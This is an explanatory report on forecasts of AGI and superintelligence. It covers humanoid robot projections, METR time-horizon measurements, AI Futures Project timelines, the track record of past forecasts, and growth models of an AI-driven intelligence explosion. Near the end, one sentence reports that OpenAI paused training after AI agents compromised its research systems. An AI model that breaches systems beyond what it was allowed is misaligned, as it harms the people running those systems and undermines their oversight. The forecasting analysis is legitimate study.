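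Banks and companies mostly forecast sales. *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a Bank of America projection of 3 billion humanoids by 2060, about 62% of them in homes. The bank expects makers to ship 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million in 2030. It also expects the cost of parts for a Chinese humanoid to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to below $17,000 by 2030. It argues mainly that ageing populations will leave employers short of workers.

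A shortage of workers creates demand for capable robots but does not improve what robots can do. To reach 3 billion humanoids by 2060, makers would have to build an average of 100 million a year from 2030, over 80 times the bank's forecast for that year, even if no robot wore out. The forecast of 90,000 for 2026 is also uncertain. Counterpoint counted just over 38,000 shipped by the end of September, so makers would need to ship more than 50,000 in the last three months of the year. The Chinese industry body's count is much higher, at 40,000 in the first half of the year, which would make 90,000 achievable.

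Investment banks earn fees when growing companies raise money, so they have some interest in optimistic forecasts, and people who sell robots or their components have a more direct one. Elon Musk aims to sell Tesla's Optimus to the public by the end of 2027, though he has warned that the rollout will be "agonizingly slow". Rene Haas, who runs the chip designer Arm, predicted in December 2025 that AI-controlled machines would automate large parts of factory work within five to ten years. He expects general-purpose humanoids that can switch between tasks as needed, which older industrial machines can't do, so his forecast depends on robots becoming much less narrow.

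Brooks has called Musk's plan for humanoid helpers in the home "pure fantasy thinking" and expects successful robots to have wheels. He and the bank disagree more about what a useful home robot will look like than about when people will be able to buy one. Lichtenberg describes household humanoids as a development for the 2040s, after the date by which Brooks hoped for dexterous hands.

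## Forecasts from measured trends, and how past forecasts have scored

Forecasters can also measure how fast AI is improving and calculate when it will reach a chosen level. The best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI completes at a stated success rate. If the recent trend continues, then by about 2029, over a decade before the popular date of 2040 for AGI, AI will be able to do software projects that take a person a working year. But the trend comes from tasks that a computer can score, and none of them involves physical work.

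### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks vary enormously in length:

| Task | Time a person needs |
|---|---|
| Pick the shell script out of four file names | 3 seconds |
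| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program to convert data between formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Speed up a tool for testing trading strategies, aiming for 30 times faster | 8 hours |

METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do the tasks as quickly as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. Each AI then tried each task about eight times, and software marked the results.

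METR then fits a curve to each AI's successes and failures. It has the same form as the Rasch model that *RoboColosseum* used for robots, but with human working time in place of an estimated difficulty:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the AI's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, the AI succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is $h/4^{1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

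If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, an AI with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of eight hours. If the same curve holds for shorter tasks, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. For work where mistakes are serious, the 99% horizon would matter more than the 50% one.

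A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long an AI can work alone. The AI often finishes such tasks much faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about two and a quarter hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

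### How fast the horizon is growing

METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth forms a straight line. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and about 110 minutes for o3, from early 2025. Along the line through these and the models between them, the horizon doubles every seven months.

Progress has been faster in recent years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

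By then the test was becoming too easy to measure the best models well. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, the 50% horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

Such errors affect individual horizons much more than the doubling time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human timings. A systematic error in the timings could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The check could not rule out bias from METR giving the harder tasks to stronger people.

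A doubling also does not always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI systems have almost as little trouble with 30-minute tasks as with two-minute ones. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling, so the finding casts more doubt on some of the past growth than on the present trend.

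METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

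### Turning a horizon into a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time needed to reach any target is

$$\text{time needed}=\text{doubling time}\times\log_2\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}$$

METR's last detailed measurement, in May 2026, found a time horizon of 3.1 hours at 80% success. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so reaching it would take 9.3 doublings.

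| Starting point | Doubling time | Time to reach 2,000 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 4 months | 37 months | June 2029 |
| 3.1 hours, May 2026 | 7 months | 65 months | October 2031 |
| 40 hours, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 20 months | July 2028 |

The last row uses the newest figures, but Faisal does not give the success rate for the working-week horizon. METR's headline horizons are for 50% success. If this one is too, the matching 80% horizon is probably seven to ten hours, and the date for a working year at 80% success moves to spring 2029, close to the first row's date.

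The forecast date depends more on the doubling time than on the starting point or the target. A seven-month doubling time puts the date more than two years later than a four-month one. If the true horizon in May was 2.3 times shorter than METR's figure, AI needs 1.2 more doublings, which take less than five months at the faster rate. Raising the target from one working year to three adds about six months at that rate.

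In 2025, Kwa and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for a 50% horizon of one working month (167 hours). Their central estimate was mid-2029, or 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. From a 50% horizon of 40 hours in November 2026, the target is about seven months away, around June 2027, so progress has thus far followed the faster trend.

### The AI Futures Project's model

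Forecasters also need to say what an AI with a one-year horizon could do, because the horizon alone does not define AGI. The AI Futures Project has tried to do this for programming. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. The group has since explained that 2027 was the single most likely year in its forecasts, and that its median dates were later.

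The project's model predicts when AI will become an "Automated Coder", meaning that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in how efficiently software uses it. At first, the forecasters used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need.

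*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. It gave METR's faster trend as one reason. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

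Kokotajlo's change of mind about the target shows a weakness in the method. Although the horizons are measured, forecasters have to judge which horizon would qualify an AI as an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it is unclear which horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be.

They now prefer a method based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they assume that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If $u$ is the uplift today, $U$ the uplift of an Automated Coder and $d$ the doubling time, then

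$$\text{time needed}=d\times\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a target of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift's excess over 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the uplift would reach the target in May 2028.

The target is easier to justify than a time horizon, but estimates of today's uplift differ widely. A METR study of programmers found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at 4 on average. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029, and an uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

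People can easily overestimate how much a tool helps them, so experiments are better evidence than surveys. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered a single task and didn't compare AI with no AI, but it suggests that uplift is still growing quickly.

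The August update combined several methods to forecast when an Automated Coder would arrive. The median dates were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, all very uncertain. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive before June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The forecasters moved their dates again on 10 November. Their main reason was METR's estimate, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance to an effect this large by November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately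 slow AI down. The term means roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

METR's estimate deserves attention because METR had unusual access to Anthropic. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check whether that evidence justifies such a large change in the forecast.

An Automated Coder is narrower than AGI. A company could replace its programmers and still need people to negotiate contracts, treat patients or choose what to build. The project has a separate milestone for AI that equals or beats top human specialists in nearly all mental work. Its forecasters now give that a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, whereas the expert panel's answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Some reports still quote 2034 as the project's date for superintelligence, but that forecast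 is from around the start of 2026, and these updates have superseded it.

### An older method based on computing power

Before researchers could measure AI's progress on realistic work, some based their forecasts on hardware. The most influential example is a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the foundation Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons with the human brain, a human childhood and the whole of evolution. She then estimated when a developer could afford it. Her median estimate was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 in 2022.

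The comparisons gave answers that differed by many orders of magnitude, so the date depended heavily on how she weighted them. Time horizons avoid this problem because they measure what AI can do instead of what it might take to build. But the tasks used to measure them come mainly from one field.

### Does progress in software carry over?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment or limited resources, and found that AI did worse on messier tasks of the same length. But it was improving about as fast on these as on the tidier ones, which suggests that messiness is more likely to delay AI than to stop it.

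The people METR timed were also new to each project. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained it. AI's results matched the contractors' times. On that basis, a 40-hour horizon equals two to eight hours of work by someone who knows the project well.

Automatic scoring is probably a larger problem. AI companies train models through reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer, so models have improved most at work that benchmarks can score. METR's November update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical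 arguments.

Tests on real office work have had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's capability index.

Naam (2026) makes the most quantitative version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on how AI performs at research tasks inside their companies. Naam uses them to calculate that the 80% horizon on this work was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google at the start of September. He estimates that the best model's horizon on METR's tasks was then 26.7 hours, more than a hundred times as long.

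That ratio is probably too high, because Naam inferred the 26.7 hours from scores on Epoch's index. METR's own measurement of 3.1 hours in May, doubling every four months, would have reached only about six hours by September, which is still 30 times as long as 12 minutes. Some of the internal tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

If AI improves equally fast on both kinds of work, a thirtyfold gap means a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months. That would move the first date in the table from 2029 to early 2031. Naam argues that the delay is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to settle this, but if the difference persists, dates based on METR's trend could be wrong by many years.

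Growth may also slow everywhere if computing power runs short. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing tenfold a year and forecast that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing budgets. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months, the same rate Faisal reported in November, so the slowdown had not yet appeared. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also expect spending on training to grow more slowly, though AI's own contribution to research could offset this.

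Even very fast progress in AI research might not produce general ability. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's findings about Anthropic concern only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research may still lack data from other fields, where data can be slow to collect. Faster work by Anthropic's researchers gives no reason to change their mind to someone who already expected such an obstacle.

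The trend doesn't cover physical work, since no METR task requires a machine to handle an object. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) does include self-driving, along with other fields such as operating a computer through its screen. METR reports similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. Apple found in experiments with a robot arm that better general models help robots, but a programming horizon of a year would not be enough to predict when a robot will be able to cook dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

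### The early forecasts were far too optimistic

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record, and two from the 1960s were wrong by decades. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be substantially solved within a generation.

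In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Hans Moravec estimated that a humanlike computer would need to perform 10 trillion operations a second. He extended the trend in computer speeds to predict that a $10 million supercomputer would run that fast before 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed in the early 2000s, but human-level AI did not follow, because nobody knew how to program it. Extrapolating time horizons carries the same risk, since the measured trend could continue for years without producing AGI.

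In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third expected it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala could not measure how accurate the open predictions were, but the similarity to failed ones gave little reason to trust them.

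### Recent forecasts have mostly been too slow

Over the past 18 months, forecasters have instead tended to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared their predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred. According to Todd, a forecaster who took the progress leaders expected within six months and predicted it would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

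Todd himself forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and by September 2026 it was at 94%, a score he had not expected until about 2030, even though he was more optimistic than most.

AI's progress on unsolved mathematics surprised people even more. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems around 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

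When the expert panel's survey opened on 20 April 2026, METR's longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a reading of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, which was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to the experts'.

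The horizon would have had to double about every seven months to get from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December. That matches METR's trend from 2019 to 2025, so the experts either relied on that trend or expected the faster growth to stop. They also gave AI only a 50% chance of reaching an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. If the horizon has kept doubling every four months since May, it reached eight hours in the autumn of 2026.

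Even people who follow the measurements closely have been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published in March, she considered that forecast much too conservative, because METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the working-week horizon in METR's November update suggests that she was right to revise her forecast.

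*AI 2027* is an exception because overall progress has been slower than in its story. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by early 2026, measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the story. In August, the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. *AI 2027* still came closer than most forecasts. Its revenue forecast was too low, with the leading AI company at an annualized $38 billion in September 2026, while Anthropic was at about $65 billion.

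### What this record means for AGI dates

Todd's comparison covers only 18 months, and its forecasts are not independent tests. Most of the errors arose because forecasters were unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and it did. They could overestimate progress if the faster pace ends. Todd also has some stake in the result because he argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he counts his own forecasts among those that were too slow.

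The record of past forecasts is good evidence about the next benchmark. If AI is forecast to need four years to reach a given score, there is reason to suspect it will take less, particularly if a computer can mark the answers. The record also weakens arguments for late AGI dates that assumed AI would improve slowly at mathematics or programming.

The record of benchmark forecasts is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. Forecasters who underestimated the benchmarks were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment, so test scores can rise long before ordinary work changes much. The forecasts also barely covered judgment or physical skill, where AI is weakest. Nobody can yet score today's AGI forecasts, because most of their dates are still in the future. The AI Futures Project's forecast will be among the first that anyone can check, since an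 AI that does all white-collar work would be easy to notice if it arrived before 2028.

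## How soon superhuman intelligence might follow AGI

Superintelligence could follow AGI within months or take decades. The main uncertainty is whether AI can speed up AI research enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements. The common forecast is that superintelligence will come "soon after" AGI, but the survey behind the 2040 date provides little support for that timing.

### What the survey respondents said

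Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. Respondents then estimated how likely HLMI was to be followed, within two years and within 30 years, by machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The table gives the median answers.

| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
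|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited authors | 5% | 50% |
| All | 10% | 75% |

The respondents thought superintelligence was unlikely to follow AGI within a year or two, and Müller and Bostrom write that the experts gave a low probability to a "fast takeoff". The combined estimate was a 75% chance within 30 years, but respondents from the AGI conferences again raised that figure. The most-cited authors saw only an even chance over the same period.

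Opinions also varied widely. The mean answer for 30 years was 62%, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points.

If the probability rises evenly between the two points, the combined medians reach 50% about 19 years after HLMI, which is 2059 counting from 2040. For the most-cited authors, whose median date for HLMI was 2050, the same calculation gives 2080. These dates are rough because each is the sum of two medians. They may also be too early for full superintelligence, since the question covered only "most professions".

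The respondents answered before AI could do any substantial AI research. There is now some evidence about how AI might improve itself, and it deserves more weight than their guesses.

### The argument for an intelligence explosion

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine far better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, a process Good called an "intelligence explosion". Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay, describes the idea as a natural thought experiment about what happens if progress continues.

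Good's argument gives a reason to expect a series of improvements, but not to expect large or quick ones. If the first redesign makes a machine 10% better, and each later redesign adds half the percentage gain of the one before, the machine never gets more than about 21% better than it was at the start.

An AI that excelled at AI research could start this process before AGI, even if it were poor at law or nursing, which is why forecasters watch for milestones such as the Automated Coder. AGI and superintelligence might then arrive close together, because the acceleration would already have begun.

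### A simple growth model

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces progress, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* applies it to AI:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt}=\theta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software quality $A$, meaning how much research a fixed set of computers can do when running the AI. $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. If $\lambda=1$, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, $\lambda$ is lower. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

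If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, whereas better software does not add human researchers. $R$ is then proportional to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress speeds up if the ratio $r=\lambda/\beta$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

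With $\beta=1$, each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before. Each doubling therefore takes about 13% less time than the last at $r=1.2$ and about 15% more at $r=0.8$. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | 10th | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r=1.2$ | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 6.0 | 3.4 | 5.8 years |
| $r=1$ | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 10 years |
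| $r=0.8$ | 12 months | 13.8 | 15.8 | 24.0 | 41.8 | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings multiply $A$ by about a thousand. At $r=1.2$, the doublings get shorter so quickly that $A$ becomes infinite after 7.7 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so physical limits must reduce $r$ before then, and the model stops applying.

The starting speed matters as much as $r$. If the first doubling takes one month instead of 12, every time in the table is divided by 12, so ten doublings take 5.8 months at $r=1.2$ and about 20 months at $r=0.8$. Progress could therefore look explosive to people living through it even if each doubling took longer than the last.

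Progress after AGI may be fast at first. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, estimates that AI software already doubles in efficiency about every six months. The computers used to train a leading model can then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, so full automation could add a huge number of researchers at once. Eth and Davidson suggest that the doubling time might then fall to a month or two. But they also describe a case in which the first capable systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

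The model also can't be used to calculate how many doublings separate AGI from superintelligence. Having a thousand times as many researchers of ordinary ability is not the same as having one of superhuman ability, although Eth and Davidson count an improvement in ability as a doubling if it adds as much useful thinking as doubling efficiency would.

### What estimates of r are based on

Nobody has measured $r$ for AI that does its own research. Researchers instead look at fields where people improved software and compare how fast the software got better with how fast research effort grew.

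| Field | Central estimate of $r$ | What researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | Playing strength, converted into equivalent computing power |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of programs that solve optimisation problems |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | Computing power needed for training |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of practice needed |
| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | Efficiency of the solvers |

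Stockfish has by far the best data. Its developers estimate how much playing strength each update adds, and they record how many tests they ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI used the number of tests to measure effort. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above 1.

For the other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of improvement over several years and a count of the people publishing papers. It describes each resulting estimate as an update on a single data point. The estimate for image recognition ranges from 0.8 to 2.4. Counting authors is also a crude measure of effort, because it treats a student's first paper and a leading laboratory's yearly output as similar.

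Epoch AI gives the chess result the most weight because of its data, and concludes that the evidence for an explosion from software alone is not strong. Forethought gives more weight to image recognition because it is closer to modern AI, and thinks $r$ is probably above 1. Both choices are reasonable, which suggests that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. All these figures are much higher than the estimates of about 0.25 to 0.32 for the whole American economy, so software seems unusually well suited to this kind of feedback.

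### What could slow the process down

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If a laboratory ran a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, many would be waiting for a turn to run experiments. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* adjusts for this by assuming that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third. Doubling the number of researchers without adding computers then raises effective research by a factor of only $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26. This cuts $r$ to a third of its previous value. For image recognition, $r$ falls from 1.4 to 0.47, so each doubling takes about 44% longer than the last.

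Forethought replies that better software also reduces the computing each experiment needs. The computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard has halved about every eight months, so the same chips can run more and more tests. This argument is strongest for small experiments. Some ideas succeed in small models but fail in large ones, and the only way to find out is to run a large test, which takes much more computing power.

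Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment in which the company gave a team of AI agents an open research problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. But the method they found did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

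Training a new model takes months, which could also slow each round of improvement. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an already trained model with fine-tuning or better tools. Forethought cites evidence that a single improvement of this kind often raises performance as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would, though only in particular areas.

Some parts of research may also stay hard to automate. If AI makes 90 hours of a 100-hour project almost instantaneous, the project still takes ten hours, so it can go at most ten times as fast. The growth model assumes that AI does all the work. Until it does, the maximum speed-up rises only when AI takes over more of the remaining work.

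That remaining work is most likely judgment. Anthropic says its Claude models still fall well short of people at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust, though it expects this gap to narrow. To measure the gap, it took 129 moments in real research sessions when a person had taken a wrong turn, and had another AI model compare the person's decision with what Claude would have done next. The best Claude model had the better idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The test is biased against people because Anthropic selected their mistakes, but the improvement over five months is still informative.

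Anthropic also argues that great insights are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This fairly describes much recent work, and it weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because someone still has to check the results. Anthropic itself expects human review to become a bottleneck if AI writes code faster than people can read it.

The exponent $\beta$ already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, so this objection is about the value of $r$. A better criticism is that $r$ may not stay constant. The estimates come from periods when research effort grew by ordinary amounts, so applying them to a sudden thousandfold increase means extrapolating far beyond anything researchers have observed.

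People could also choose to slow down. In July 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after AI agents compromised its research systems. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI's chief scientist called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to set mandatory safety rules.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) allows for limits such as these and puts the probability that the acceleration would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one at about 60%. Davidson's post about the paper puts the chance of more than ten years' progress in under a year at about 20%. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-4 and the models of late 2026. Another jump of that size within a year would be extraordinary, but whether it would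 turn AGI into superintelligence is guesswork.

### Chips, factories and robots

So far the computers have stayed the same and only the software has improved. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development:

- **Software:** AI finds better algorithms, training methods and data for existing chips.
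- **Chip technology:** AI designs better chips, so each new one does more computation.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build more factories, which make more chips.

Software can improve in days, because a laboratory only has to install the new version. A better chip design has to be manufactured before it is useful. Increasing production requires new buildings, machinery, power stations and mines, which take years to build. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect the hardware loops to start more gradually, but think they could eventually become very fast. These loops would matter even if software progress stalled.

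Robots could determine how fast chip production grows. At first, AI could direct human builders and technicians, but their numbers can't double every year. Production could keep accelerating only if robots did most of the physical work, including making more robots. Today's robots are far from able to do this, since they fail at most unfamiliar tasks and the most adaptable ones are slow.

The growth model shows how physical production could limit software as well. If $r$ is below 1 and the stock of computers grows at a steady rate $g_c$, software growth settles at

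$$g_A=\frac{r}{1-r}\,g_c$$

At $r=0.8$, software grows four times as fast as computing power. Its growth no longer dies out, but it is still limited by how fast computing power grows. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on AI research, the expert panel's median forecast was that the capacity of the world's largest data centres would grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, doubling about every four and a half years. If computing power grew only that fast, software at $r=0.8$ would double about every 13 months. But computing power should grow faster than electricity use, because chips are becoming more efficient.

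The type of acceleration also affects who benefits. Davidson and colleagues think a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country, while growth that needed factories would spread it across many countries and industries.

If $r$ for software is above 1 after allowing for experiments, superintelligence could arrive while robots are still clumsy. If $r$ is below 1, how soon it arrives depends much more on how quickly people and machines can build things.

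### What the laboratories reported in 2026

AI now does a large share of the work at the leading laboratories, but it is harder to tell how much this speeds up their progress.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work. But in the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

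A second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), gave newer figures in November. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Results varied widely by task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run finished models. Such variation would be expected if some tasks stay hard to automate. According to the September report, success rates generally rose between January and July. These rates may understate how fast agents are improving, because researchers tend to give agents harder work as they get better.

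These are measures of activity, and OpenAI says that overall progress probably won't rise as fast. METR tried to measure progress itself when it examined Anthropic over 11 weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

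METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic is now progressing twice as fast as before, it would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast without AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

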